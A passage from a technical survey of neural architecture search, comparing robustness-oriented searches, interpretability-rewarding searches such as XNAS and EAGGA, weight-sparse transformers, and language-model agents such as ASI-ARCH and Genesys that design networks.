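Resistance to FGSM after standard training seems to be a poor guide to which network will be most robust after adversarial training. Of the seven networks Mok and colleagues tested, RobNet-free had the lowest FGSM accuracy after standard training (37.0%) but the second-highest AutoAttack accuracy after adversarial training. The rank correlation between these two measures is only 0.32, while clean accuracy after standard training has a correlation of 0.64 with the same AutoAttack accuracy. Seven networks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result gives little reason to prefer FGSM accuracy for scoring networks.

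Even among adversarially trained networks, the best design under a moderate attack may not be the best under a strong one. When Mok and colleagues made the AdvRush penalty ten times as strong, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 53.7% under 20-step PGD but fell from 50.0% to 49.1% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy also fell, from 87.3% to 83.0%.

Scores that use gradients are also limited because they describe the loss only near the original image. In the earlier example of a loss with a slope of 0.05 and a curvature of 0.02, the slope predicts 0.05 of the 0.06 rise when the input changes by 1, but only 0.40 of the 1.04 rise when it changes by 8. A Jacobian score has this weakness because it ignores curvature. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that this is why their Jacobian version was slightly less robust than the certified one.

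AdvRush partly avoids the problem by comparing gradients at two points that are 1.5 apart. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a full FGSM step at ε = 8 on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 1.7, so the penalty covers most of that distance. However, it checks only one of the many directions an attacker could choose.

A Lipschitz bound holds at every distance, but it can be far too loose. If each of eight cells can at most double a change in its input, the bound for all eight is 2^8 = 256, even if no real image produces a change close to that. Two designs can therefore have very different bounds but similar robustness. *LiST* adds that a rigid limit on the constant often keeps a network from fitting the data well. In the RACL paper, the network was still more robust than the other searched networks at every attack size tested, from about ε = 3 to ε = 18. This is evidence against a sudden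 failure at larger attack sizes, though Mok and colleagues' retraining casts doubt on how large the network's advantage is.

The main results for RobNets, AdvRush, RACL, DSRNA and NERO-Net don't cover images with ordinary corruptions such as blur or noise. The best evidence on whether searching for resistance to attacks helps with such images comes from Jung and colleagues' searches in NAS-Bench-201, where choosing designs by their accuracy under the FGSM attack slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Such a search should therefore not be expected to improve accuracy on images degraded by bad weather or a dirty lens.

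### The cost of the search

Robust searches based on DARTS take little compute. Gambella and colleagues list about 0.5 GPU-days for RACL, 4.3 for RNAS and 3.6 to 4 for WsrNAS. For comparison, Hosseini and colleagues list 0.3 for P-DARTS and 4.0 for the original DARTS, neither of which selects for robustness. Hosseini and colleagues cut the certified version of their own search from 4 GPU-days to 0.5, which lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD from 59.9% to 57.8%.

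Searches that attack or train each candidate take more compute. RobNet's 1,000 candidates needed 3,000 epochs of adversarial training in total, equivalent to 15 full training runs of 200 epochs, in addition to training the supernet. The NERO-Net search could take up to 1,000 hours of training and still had to use the weakest attack.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* also measures how much lower clean accuracy is for robust models than for their counterparts with standard training. The last column uses only counterparts with exactly the same architecture.

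| Images and attack limit | Robust models | Average loss of clean accuracy (points) | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit of 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ε = 4 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The models date from 2024 or earlier, so robustness may reduce clean accuracy less now. On CIFAR-10, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 84.6% in 2020 to 91.4% in 2024.

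Robust search does little to reduce the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. In Mok and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10.3 points for AdvRush, 10.0 for DenseNet-121 and 12.1 for P-DARTS. AdvRush had the highest clean accuracy afterwards partly because it also had the highest before.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% under AutoAttack. It is a very large WideResNet, a hand-designed architecture. Its lead over AdvRush under AutoAttack is about ten times AdvRush's lead over DenseNet-121. The most robust models in the other three groups also use hand-designed architectures, either WideResNet or Swin, a vision transformer. Larger networks, more data and better training have evidently mattered more than robust architecture search.

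### Does robust search beat clean search?

The alternative to a robust search is to search for clean accuracy and then train the winner adversarially. The most direct comparisons, all after adversarial training and under AutoAttack, give mixed results:

| Robust search | Clean search | Difference in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvRush | P-DARTS | +1.5 |
| RobNet-free | P-DARTS | 0.0 |
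| RACL | P-DARTS | −0.9 |
| NERO-Net | NSGA-Net | about −6 |

AdvRush is the only one of the four with a clear lead, which may be partly due to chance. Mok and colleagues report one figure per network, whereas the ten adversarially trained copies of NERO-Net and NSGA-Net varied by 0.7 to 0.9 points around their averages. If AdvRush and P-DARTS vary as much, chance would often produce a difference of a point between them. AdvRush is also larger than P-DARTS. With a penalty ten times as strong, the search chose a network closer to P-DARTS in size, with 3.7 million weights, and it led P-DARTS by 0.6 points.

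These results agree with the gain of only 0.3 points in NAS-Bench-201 after adversarial training. So robust search has not reliably beaten clean search followed by adversarial training. Someone with extra compute would probably gain more by adversarially training several of the best designs from a clean search and comparing them under AutoAttack.

Robust search can find designs that resist weak attacks better when networks are given only standard training. These designs offer little protection against a determined attacker, with accuracy under PGD of 1.9% for RACL and 0.13% for NERO-Net.

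## Searches that reward interpretability

A search can only rank designs by a number, and there is no agreed measure of interpretability (the usual term for analyzability in this literature), so a search that rewards it optimizes a proxy. Carmichael and colleagues point out that a good explanation depends on who needs it, what they want to know and what kind of data the model uses.

Some work on "interpretable" architecture search aims to explain the search rather than the model it finds. In *Building Optimal Neural Architectures using Interpretable Knowledge*, Mills, Han and colleagues (2024) give each operation or group of layers an importance score, learned from the measured performance of designs that contain it. The scores show which parts make a network accurate, and people can use them to build good networks without searching. But knowing that a convolution on a certain edge raises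 accuracy doesn't explain why the finished network labels a particular photograph a cat.

### Asking people

The most direct score comes from testing people. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, measured how long people take to work out what a model will predict. For model M and input x, the score is

$$\mathrm{HIS}(x,M)=\max\bigl(0,\;T_{\max}-\bar T(x,M)\bigr)$$

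where T̄ is the average response time and T_max is a cap that excludes outliers. The program averages this over a sample of inputs. Because every score needs a user study, it first trains a varied collection of models that all pass an accuracy threshold. It then uses the scores so far to choose which model to test on people next.

Most of the models were decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of simple questions that a person can follow. People can't follow a neural network's arithmetic this way, so for the networks, participants saw a small tree fitted to approximate the network near one input. Their response times therefore depend on how simple that tree is, and it may leave out much of what the network does.

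Lage and colleagues also compared four stand-ins that need no participants, including the number of nodes in the tree and the number of features it uses. The model that ranked best on one could rank far down on another. Tests with machine-learning researchers suggested that different stand-ins suit different datasets. Lage and colleagues also cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees, so a search for short trees would not have given those doctors the kind of model they preferred.

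Tests on people can mislead too. A common test for vision networks shows participants some images that strongly activate one unit of the network and some that barely do, then asks which of two new images also activates it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the activation ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer.

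This reverses the ranking in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which scored ResNet-50 at 83% and the transformer at 80%. The transformer scored about 26 points above its own baseline, while ResNet-50 scored about 23 points above its own. A search that optimized the raw test score would have selected ResNet-50.

### XNAS

Carmichael and colleagues built a search called XNAS that scores interpretability without any participants. Their score, introspectability, is high when a network responds very differently to different classes. The program shows the network validation images of each class, records the output of every unit in every layer, and averages these outputs within each class. If Φ̄^(c) is the resulting list of averages for class c, and there are N classes, then

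$$\text{Introspectability}=\frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{c<k}D\bigl(\bar\Phi^{(c)},\bar\Phi^{(k)}\bigr),\qquad D(a,b)=1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

D is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists are proportional and 1 when they have no overlap. Suppose a network has only two units, whose average outputs are 4 and 1 for cats and 3 and 2 for dogs. The distance is then 0.06. If the averages for dogs were 1 and 4, it would be 0.53, because each animal would activate a different unit most strongly.

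XNAS is an evolutionary search on NAS-Bench-201. It prefers parents on the Pareto front of accuracy and introspectability, and each child combines parts of two parents' cells, with some random changes. Carmichael and colleagues compared it with an evolutionary search that scored only accuracy:

| Images | Objective | Best accuracy (%) | Median accuracy (%) | Highest introspectability | Median introspectability |
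|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | accuracy | 99.1 | 98.8 | 0.353 | 0.255 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | both | 99.1 | 98.6 | 0.390 | 0.258 |
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 87.7 | 84.3 | 0.328 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10 | both | 87.9 | 74.6 | 0.552 | 0.196 |
| ImageNet-16-120 | accuracy | 47.8 | 44.9 | 0.301 | 0.053 |
| ImageNet-16-120 | both | 47.3 | 39.1 | 0.317 | 0.104 |

On CIFAR-10, the two-objective search more than doubles median introspectability, from 0.077 to 0.196, while the best accuracy stays about the same, at 87.9%. But that accuracy is for the single most accurate network, while 0.196 is the median for a population whose median accuracy is only 74.6%, almost ten points below that of the accuracy search. The two-objective search is designed to keep introspectable networks even when they are inaccurate, and these raise the median. Some of the most introspectable networks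 do no better than guessing. On MNIST, where the two populations are almost equally accurate, their median introspectability is almost equal too.

A fair comparison would hold accuracy fixed. For example, one could run both searches several times and take the most introspectable network with at least 87% accuracy from each run. The difference between the two searches would show how much introspectability can be gained without giving up accuracy.

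Carmichael and colleagues instead compare the two fronts by hypervolume, the area that a front covers on a plot of accuracy against introspectability, counting only accuracy above chance. On CIFAR-10, it rises from 0.237 to 0.293. This is better than comparing medians because it takes both objectives into account, but the gain could still come entirely from poor networks. The accuracy search's front ends at an introspectability of 0.328. Adding one network with 35% accuracy and an introspectability of 0.552 would increase the area by at least

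$$(0.552-0.328)\times(0.35-0.10)=0.056$$

which is the whole gain.

The researchers also describe a clear trade-off between accuracy and introspectability, but every Pareto front has a trade-off, so their analysis of the cells is more informative. The more accurate designs on the front have more convolutions and fewer pooling operations, while the more introspectable ones have the opposite pattern and fewer weights. An accuracy search would therefore tend to fill cells with the operations that lower introspectability, which fits the low median introspectability of its designs. This suggests selection against introspectability, but the main comparison includes no randomly picked designs to confirm it. Such a baseline would also have to exclude networks that perform no better than chance.

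Introspectability also depends on training. When Carmichael and colleagues added it to the training loss of networks on the CIFAR-10 front, the highest score rose from 0.552 to 0.654, and the best accuracy was 87.7%. The extra calculation slowed training by several orders of magnitude.

For ImageNet-16-120 they used a version weighted by how closely related two class names are in WordNet, a database of English words. They wanted to avoid penalizing a network for responding similarly to similar animals. But their formula multiplies each distance by the similarity of the two names, so it gives the most weight to pairs with similar names.

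### Does introspectability track human understanding?

Carmichael and colleagues tested whether the score is useful with automated checks instead of participants. In one, they compared an image's activations with the average activations of each class and treated closeness as confidence. For networks with an introspectability above 0.18, this was a better guide to accuracy than the network's own probabilities. In another, they gave 20% of the images wrong labels and checked the most suspicious fifth of the images. The detection rate was about 20% higher with a highly introspectable network.

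These benefits are useful to someone debugging a network. But a high score should be expected to help, because both checks rely on the distances between class activations, which the score measures. In the two-unit example, separate units for cats and dogs show which animal the network favours, but not whether the cat unit responds to whiskers or to the sofas that cats sit on.

The score is also easy to game. Carmichael and colleagues note that someone could attach blocks after the network's final layer and discard their output, which would change the score without changing any prediction. Their search can't do this because NAS-Bench-201 fixes everything outside the cell, but a search that can add layers freely might do so by accident.

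### Accuracy and interpretability in vision networks

Studies with human participants don't show that accurate vision networks are generally harder to understand. The networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* ranged from about 60% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet, and their interpretability varied much less. The newest designs were less interpretable than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Interpretability was unrelated to accuracy when participants saw real images, but it fell as accuracy rose when they saw synthetic images made to activate a unit. These results come from the test whose baselines Colin and colleagues found uneven.

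Colin and colleagues designed a replacement test that gave participants no wrong answer to rule out. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into thousands of features that ideally each stand for one concept. Participants saw examples of a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new photograph or described it in words. The team analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people, covering six vision transformers. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a transformer trained on labelled images scored 86. Four foundation models, which are trained on broad data for many uses, scored between 71 and 80.

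The foundation models' wider abilities don't explain the gap, because performance on other tasks did not correlate with interpretability on any benchmark the team examined. With six models, the team could have detected only a strong correlation. If the two are also uncorrelated within a search space, a search that optimizes accuracy would not select for or against interpretability.

Two other properties did predict interpretability: how small an area of the image a feature responds to, and whether the model groups objects into the same broad categories as people do. A search could score both without participants. Participants' sense of understanding would be a poor objective, because they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which scored lowest on the clicking task.

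*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers computed measures of how clear a unit's concept is and how many different concepts it responds to. In user studies, these measures correlated with human judgments at above 0.74, a check that introspectability lacks. By these measures, smaller and less accurate convolutional networks are usually less interpretable, whereas in XNAS the smaller and less accurate designs were more introspectable. Whether accuracy conflicts with interpretability therefore depends on the measure and on which networks are compared.

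### AutoML for tables

Interpretability is easier to score for tables than for images, because each input already has a meaning, such as a temperature or an income. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, count three things in a model f with p features:

$$\mathrm{NF}(f)=\frac{\text{features used}}{p},\qquad \mathrm{NI}(f)=\frac{\text{interacting pairs}}{p(p-1)/2},\qquad \mathrm{NNM}(f)=\frac{\text{non-monotone features}}{p}$$

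Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. If feature 1 interacts with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, the researchers also count features 1 and 3 as a pair, which penalizes interactions among many features. A feature is monotone if raising it either never lowers the prediction or never raises it. For example, a loan model is monotone in income if a higher income never lowers the predicted chance of repayment.

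Their evolutionary search, EAGGA, minimizes all three counts and maximizes AUC. It tunes XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many decision trees. Besides the usual settings, the search selects which features the model may use, which ones may interact and which must have a monotone effect on the prediction. The table shows results for predicting high-ozone days from 72 weather measurements.

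| Model | AUC | Features used | Interacting pairs | Non-monotone features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost tuned for AUC only | 0.915 | 72 | 100% | 72 |
| EAGGA, highest AUC | 0.906 | 31 | 15% | 31 |
| EAGGA, no interactions | 0.895 | 32 | 0% | 25 |
| EAGGA, five features | 0.878 | 5 | 0% | 1 |
| EAGGA, one feature | 0.802 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Elastic-Net (a linear model) | 0.894 | 57 | 0% | 0 |

Accepting an AUC 0.009 lower removes more than half of the features and 85% of the interactions. If the reduction is 0.037, only five features remain and they don't interact, so a person could see the whole model by drawing one curve for each. This is a single example, but results were similar over ten runs on the philippine dataset, which has 308 features. The best EAGGA models there averaged an AUC of 0.860 with 29% of the features and 11% of the interactions, compared with 0.864 for XGBoost models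 that used everything.

Tuning XGBoost neglected interpretability, since models with far fewer parts performed nearly as well. A search on AUC alone does not penalize a model for keeping a feature that adds almost nothing. In 40% of runs (ten on each of 20 datasets), EAGGA found a model that was at least as good as the tuned XGBoost model on all four objectives and better on at least one.

Rewarding interpretability is not enough if the search space contains few interpretable models. Schneider and colleagues compared EAGGA with a search that had the same four objectives but could change only XGBoost's usual settings. EAGGA usually found a better Pareto front and did worse only on datasets with few features.

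The counts are crude because a feature that affects one split in one tree counts as much as the most important one. The researchers also count every feature of an unconstrained XGBoost model as non-monotone because nothing guarantees otherwise, so some of the improvement in the last column may come from the counting rule. In the ozone example, the linear model has a higher AUC than any fully monotone model that EAGGA found (0.894 against 0.874), though it uses more features. A model that uses 29% of 308 features still uses about 90, and Schneider and colleagues warn that a model with low counts can still be complex. They also warn that experts have to check whether its choice of features makes sense.

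### Weight-sparse transformers

For language models, the main attempts to build in interpretability are designed by people, not found by a search, but they still show what a search would have to give up. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The fraction allowed to be nonzero started at 100% and fell over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This leaves each unit with only a few connections for a person to trace.

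To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program looks for the smallest circuit, the part of the network that can do the task alone. It removes as many nodes as it can, freezing each one's output at its average value, while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15. The measure is the geometric mean of the number of edges, or nonzero weights, in the 20 circuits:

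$$\bar E=(E_1\times E_2\times\dots\times E_{20})^{1/20}$$

The geometric mean keeps one huge circuit from dominating the result. For two circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary mean is 505.

Circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on general Python code. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One unit detects a quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

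The team also explained a circuit that tracks whether one list is nested inside another. The circuit averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is better evidence that researchers understand a model than a small circuit is, because the prediction could have been wrong.

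Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. If the total size grows while the number of nonzero weights stays fixed, circuit size and loss both fall, so larger models have a better trade-off. The team could not maintain this improvement beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes doing so as a challenge.

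Training on more text also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. This is a small, direct example of the usual objective conflicting with interpretability, with the network's design fixed.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested sparse models without choosing tasks in advance. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". The rule passed only if it accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect, covered no more than half of the text, and kept working on new text.

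About 15% of nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues passed, compared with 0.4% in a standard dense model. In the fairest comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and training text, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights have no short description that holds up.

### When small circuits mislead

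Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. They also optimize it hard, using an automated tuner that tries 256 settings of the program that searches for small circuits, for every model and task. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which replicates their work using short stories, shows how optimizing this proxy can go wrong.

The replication confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, though the advantage was weaker on one of its three tasks. It also included a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. There was no reason for the model to have learned this, yet the program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. The program presumably built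 the nonsense circuit from parts that do other things in the full model.

Circuits for sensible tasks could be wrong too. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Every example used to find the circuit had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong because they relied on this shortcut, which the full model did not use.

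These failures concern the method of extracting circuits and don't show that sparse training is useless. The replication also set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Its author now suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. A search that rewarded small circuits would also tend to favor them over faithful ones, so it would need a second score for whether a circuit matches what the full model does.

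The tools also affect how hard a dense model is to analyse. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the individual neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoder features. A score based on one tool may therefore penalize designs that a better tool could explain.

### Limiting active neurons

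Another way to make a language model easier to analyse is to limit how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the number of neurons per layer and the number K that may be active for each piece of text. To score each model, they had another language model describe what activates a neuron, then use only that description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new examples, a test on which guessing would score 0.5.

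| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |

The sparse model needs eight times as many neurons as the dense one to reach the same loss. Across all 35 models, the loss approximately follows

$$\mathcal{L}(M,K)=1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$$

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide cancels that. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that large models could afford this, but their own models have only five layers.

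Their 35 models also form a small search space. Loss falls as layers get wider and as the limit on active neurons loosens, so a search on loss alone would choose the widest model with no limit. A random pick would have a limit four times out of five, since 28 of the models do. If those 28 score anything like the one in the table, a search on loss would select against analyzability. The comparison covers only one of them, so this is a guess about the whole space.

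## AI agents that design neural networks

The searches in earlier sections pick only from a set of designs that people fixed in advance. Several teams have instead handed the search to an AI agent, a large language model that can take actions such as editing files and starting training runs. The agent writes each network as code, so it can use any layer it can program. It reads the results of earlier experiments, and often research papers, before it proposes the next experiment. People still choose the score that determines which designs are kept.

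### One cycle of ASI-ARCH

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system built to improve linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token (a word or part of one) with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention keeps a running summary of the text instead, so the computation only doubles. The search started from DeltaNet, a hand-designed linear-attention network.

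The system keeps a pool of the 50 highest-scoring designs so far. In each cycle, it draws one parent from the top ten and four more examples from the other 40. It also searches about 150 notes on some 100 research papers for three that match the weaknesses of earlier designs. A language model reads all of this, then writes the code for a changed layer and a short explanation of the change.

Before any training, another model compares the explanation with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects the proposal if it only repeats them. Automated tests and a language model then check the code, mainly for layers that have access to the tokens they are supposed to predict and layers whose computation grows too quickly with the length of the text.

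The system then trains a network with 20 million parameters on about a billion tokens. If the code crashes, a debugging agent reads the error message and fixes the code. A monitor stops runs that are more than twice as slow as DeltaNet or have a suspiciously low loss. The system tests the trained network on 500 examples from each benchmark. A language model then compares the results with those of the parent and similar designs, and stores its analysis for later cycles.

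The fitness score has three equal parts:

$$\text{Fitness}=\tfrac{1}{3}\bigl[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}})+\sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}})+J\bigr],\qquad J=\frac{s-1}{9}$$

The two Δ's are the improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and benchmark score. σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when there is no improvement. The team scaled it to respond mainly to differences within 10% of DeltaNet. J is based on s, a language model's rating of the design from 1 to 10. On this scale, DeltaNet is set at 5 and its hand-designed successor, Gated DeltaNet, at 10.

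DeltaNet would therefore have a fitness of (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.44)/3 = 0.48. A hypothetical design with 0.8 for loss, 0.7 for benchmarks and a rating of 7 would have (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.67)/3 = 0.72. The system discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because the layer probably has access to the answers.

The rating covers complexity, computational efficiency, elegance and novelty. After about 900 experiments, the sigmoid had flattened so much that further gains in loss and accuracy barely raised the fitness, so the rating mattered more, as Xu and colleagues intended. Favouring simple, elegant layers might make the networks easier to analyse, but favouring novelty might make them harder to analyse. The rating also applies to the design, whereas much of the difficulty in understanding a network comes from its trained weights.

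The loss term rewards calibration to some extent, because log loss is a proper scoring rule and the networks see each passage only once.

### What "state of the art" means here

The search ran 1,773 experiments and used about 10,000 GPU-hours. It produced 1,350 designs that beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. The team retrained about 150 of them with 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art, meaning that in this test they had a lower training loss and higher average accuracy than both DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet.

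Xu and colleagues then trained 1.3-billion-parameter versions of five of the 105 networks on 15 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Mamba2 is another hand-designed network.

| Network | 8 benchmarks used in the search | 6 new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
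| Five discovered networks, average | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |
| Best discovered network | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |

The best network beats DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's lead of 0.34. On average, the five networks led DeltaNet by 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search but only 0.29 on the new ones. This could be overfitting, or the new benchmarks may be harder to improve on. Mamba2, which this search played no part in designing, also did worse on them, leading DeltaNet by 0.71 points on the first group and trailing it by 0.13 on the second.

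Gated DeltaNet, which defines the top of the rating scale, did better than DeltaNet with 340 million parameters but worse here. Small differences between designs can evidently reverse as networks grow.

The discovered networks also train 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and need 42% to 99% more memory. Only the language model's rating and the monitor's loose speed limit accounted for efficiency, so the search did little to penalize slow training or high memory use.

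### What other agents optimize

Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, built Genesys, which also designs language models. It starts from five hand-designed networks, including a standard transformer. One agent proposes a change, another reviews the proposal, and others write the code one unit at a time. The fitness of a design B is its average performance over M tasks and K model sizes:

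$$\mathcal{F}(B)=\frac{1}{MK}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathrm{Perf}(B,D_i,S_j)$$

Here D_i is a task and S_j a model size. Genesys produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them. Its budget allowed for about 1,000 networks with 14 million parameters but only five with 350 million, so it judged most designs using very small networks.

The average fitness of new designs rose by about 7 points over the first 1,000. In the final test at 350 million parameters, however, the best new design averaged 61.81% and the standard transformer 61.78%. The other four new designs did worse than both the transformer and Mamba2. Cheng and colleagues report that the new designs won on six of nine benchmarks, but those wins are spread across five designs.

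Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, describe an agent that edits a training program, runs it for five minutes and keeps the change if the score improves. The score is validation bits per byte:

$$\mathrm{bpb}=\frac{-\sum_i\log_2 p(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{\text{number of bytes of text}}$$

where p is the probability that the network gives to token x_i after reading the earlier ones. This is log loss in different units. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the score comparable if the agent changes how the program splits text into tokens. The agent's own weights also change through reinforcement learning, with a reward for improvement and a bonus for efficiency.

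The paper is weak evidence. Its reward formula has the wrong sign, so it would penalize improvement, although the algorithm later in the paper rewards it. Its novelty bonus is largest for edits that most resemble earlier ones. The paper also reports fine-tuning the weights of Claude Sonnet 4, but Anthropic has not released those weights.

In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), two language models ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. They specified each network by filling in a configuration file rather than writing it freely. The file allowed 108,000 combinations of discrete choices, plus continuous settings such as the learning rate. The score was average precision, which is high when a network ranks real collisions above other clips. Like AUC, it depends only on the ranking, so it does not measure calibration.

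AgentNAS, the system from Jeong and colleagues, uses a language model to propose up to 160 networks. The model divides the best one into slots and writes several alternatives for each slot. These alternatives form the search space, and an evolutionary search tries up to 160 combinations of them.

EvoTreeNAD, from Yu, Jiu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTreeNAD*, arranges designs in a family tree. The reward for a design s is

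$$R(s)=r(S(s))+\lambda\,g(\text{number of parameters})$$

where S is the validation score after a short training run, r puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, g is higher for smaller networks, and λ sets how much size counts. To choose which branch to extend, the program averages the rewards of the best designs in each branch. A promising family therefore isn't penalized for its failures.

The table also includes an agent that Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) observed for ten weeks in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. The last column summarizes each paper's main results.

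| System | Score that selects designs | Reported afterwards | Robustness, calibration or analyzability measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-ARCH | training loss, benchmark score, language model's rating | accuracy, perplexity, speed, memory | no, though loss and perplexity partly reflect calibration |
| Genesys | average performance over tasks and sizes | accuracy on nine benchmarks | no |
| AutoResearch-RL | validation bits per byte, efficiency bonus | validation bits per byte | no, though bits per byte partly reflects calibration |
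| Li's two agents | average precision | average precision | no |
| AgentNAS | usual metric for each task | the same metric on test data | no |
| EvoTreeNAD | short-run validation score, size | test accuracy, AUC, size | no |
| Safdar and Saadeldin's agent | accuracy | accuracy, the agent's behaviour | no |

Some of these papers use terms such as "robustness" and "confidence" differently from this report. In the AgentNAS paper, "robustness" means getting similar results with different random seeds, language models and search algorithms. In ASI-ARCH's prompts, it means that code runs with any batch size. In Genesys, a design's "confidence" is the number of model sizes at which the system has tested it. Cheng and colleagues leave the intelligibility of their designs to future work.

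Without measurements of robustness, calibration and interpretability, any harm or improvement would have gone unnoticed, so the missing measurements are not evidence that these networks are fragile, overconfident or hard to analyse.

### Agents with several objectives

ASI-ARCH, AutoResearch-RL and EvoTreeNAD each combine several objectives into one number. The EvoTreeNAD searches found one network with 7.03 million parameters and 2.05% test error on CIFAR-10, and another with 2.25 million parameters and 2.38% error. Yu and colleagues describe two other agent systems with more than one objective. RevoNAD uses multi-objective evolutionary selection, and LeMo-NADe generates designs to meet the user's requirements.

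AgentNAS can treat an extra objective as a constraint. The user states a limit in the prompt, such as a maximum number of parameters, and the program rejects any network that exceeds it. The same method would work for a minimum robust accuracy or a maximum ECE if the program measured it for every candidate. Measuring ECE would take little extra computation because the program already runs each network on validation data. Measuring robust accuracy would take more because the program would have to attack every network.

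### Do agents change architectures or only settings?

Li concludes that the dashcam agents did real architecture search, because architecture explained 94% of the variance in average precision. But this figure measures how much results differed between architectures, not how often the agents changed them, and it falls to 50% when every architecture counts equally.

Most of the effect also came from the choice of pretrained network that turns video frames into features. The agents picked this network from a list of six and did not change its weights. Among experiments with the best one, V-JEPA 2, the choice of subsequent layers explained only 3.5% of the variance. The agents still did better than random search, with a best average precision of 0.985 after 50 experiments, compared with 0.965 for random configurations.

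Most of the changes in AutoResearch-RL's best program were to training settings, such as a higher learning rate, weaker weight decay and a new schedule for limiting gradients. The two architectural changes were an extra normalization step in the attention layers and an increase from 12 to 14 layers.

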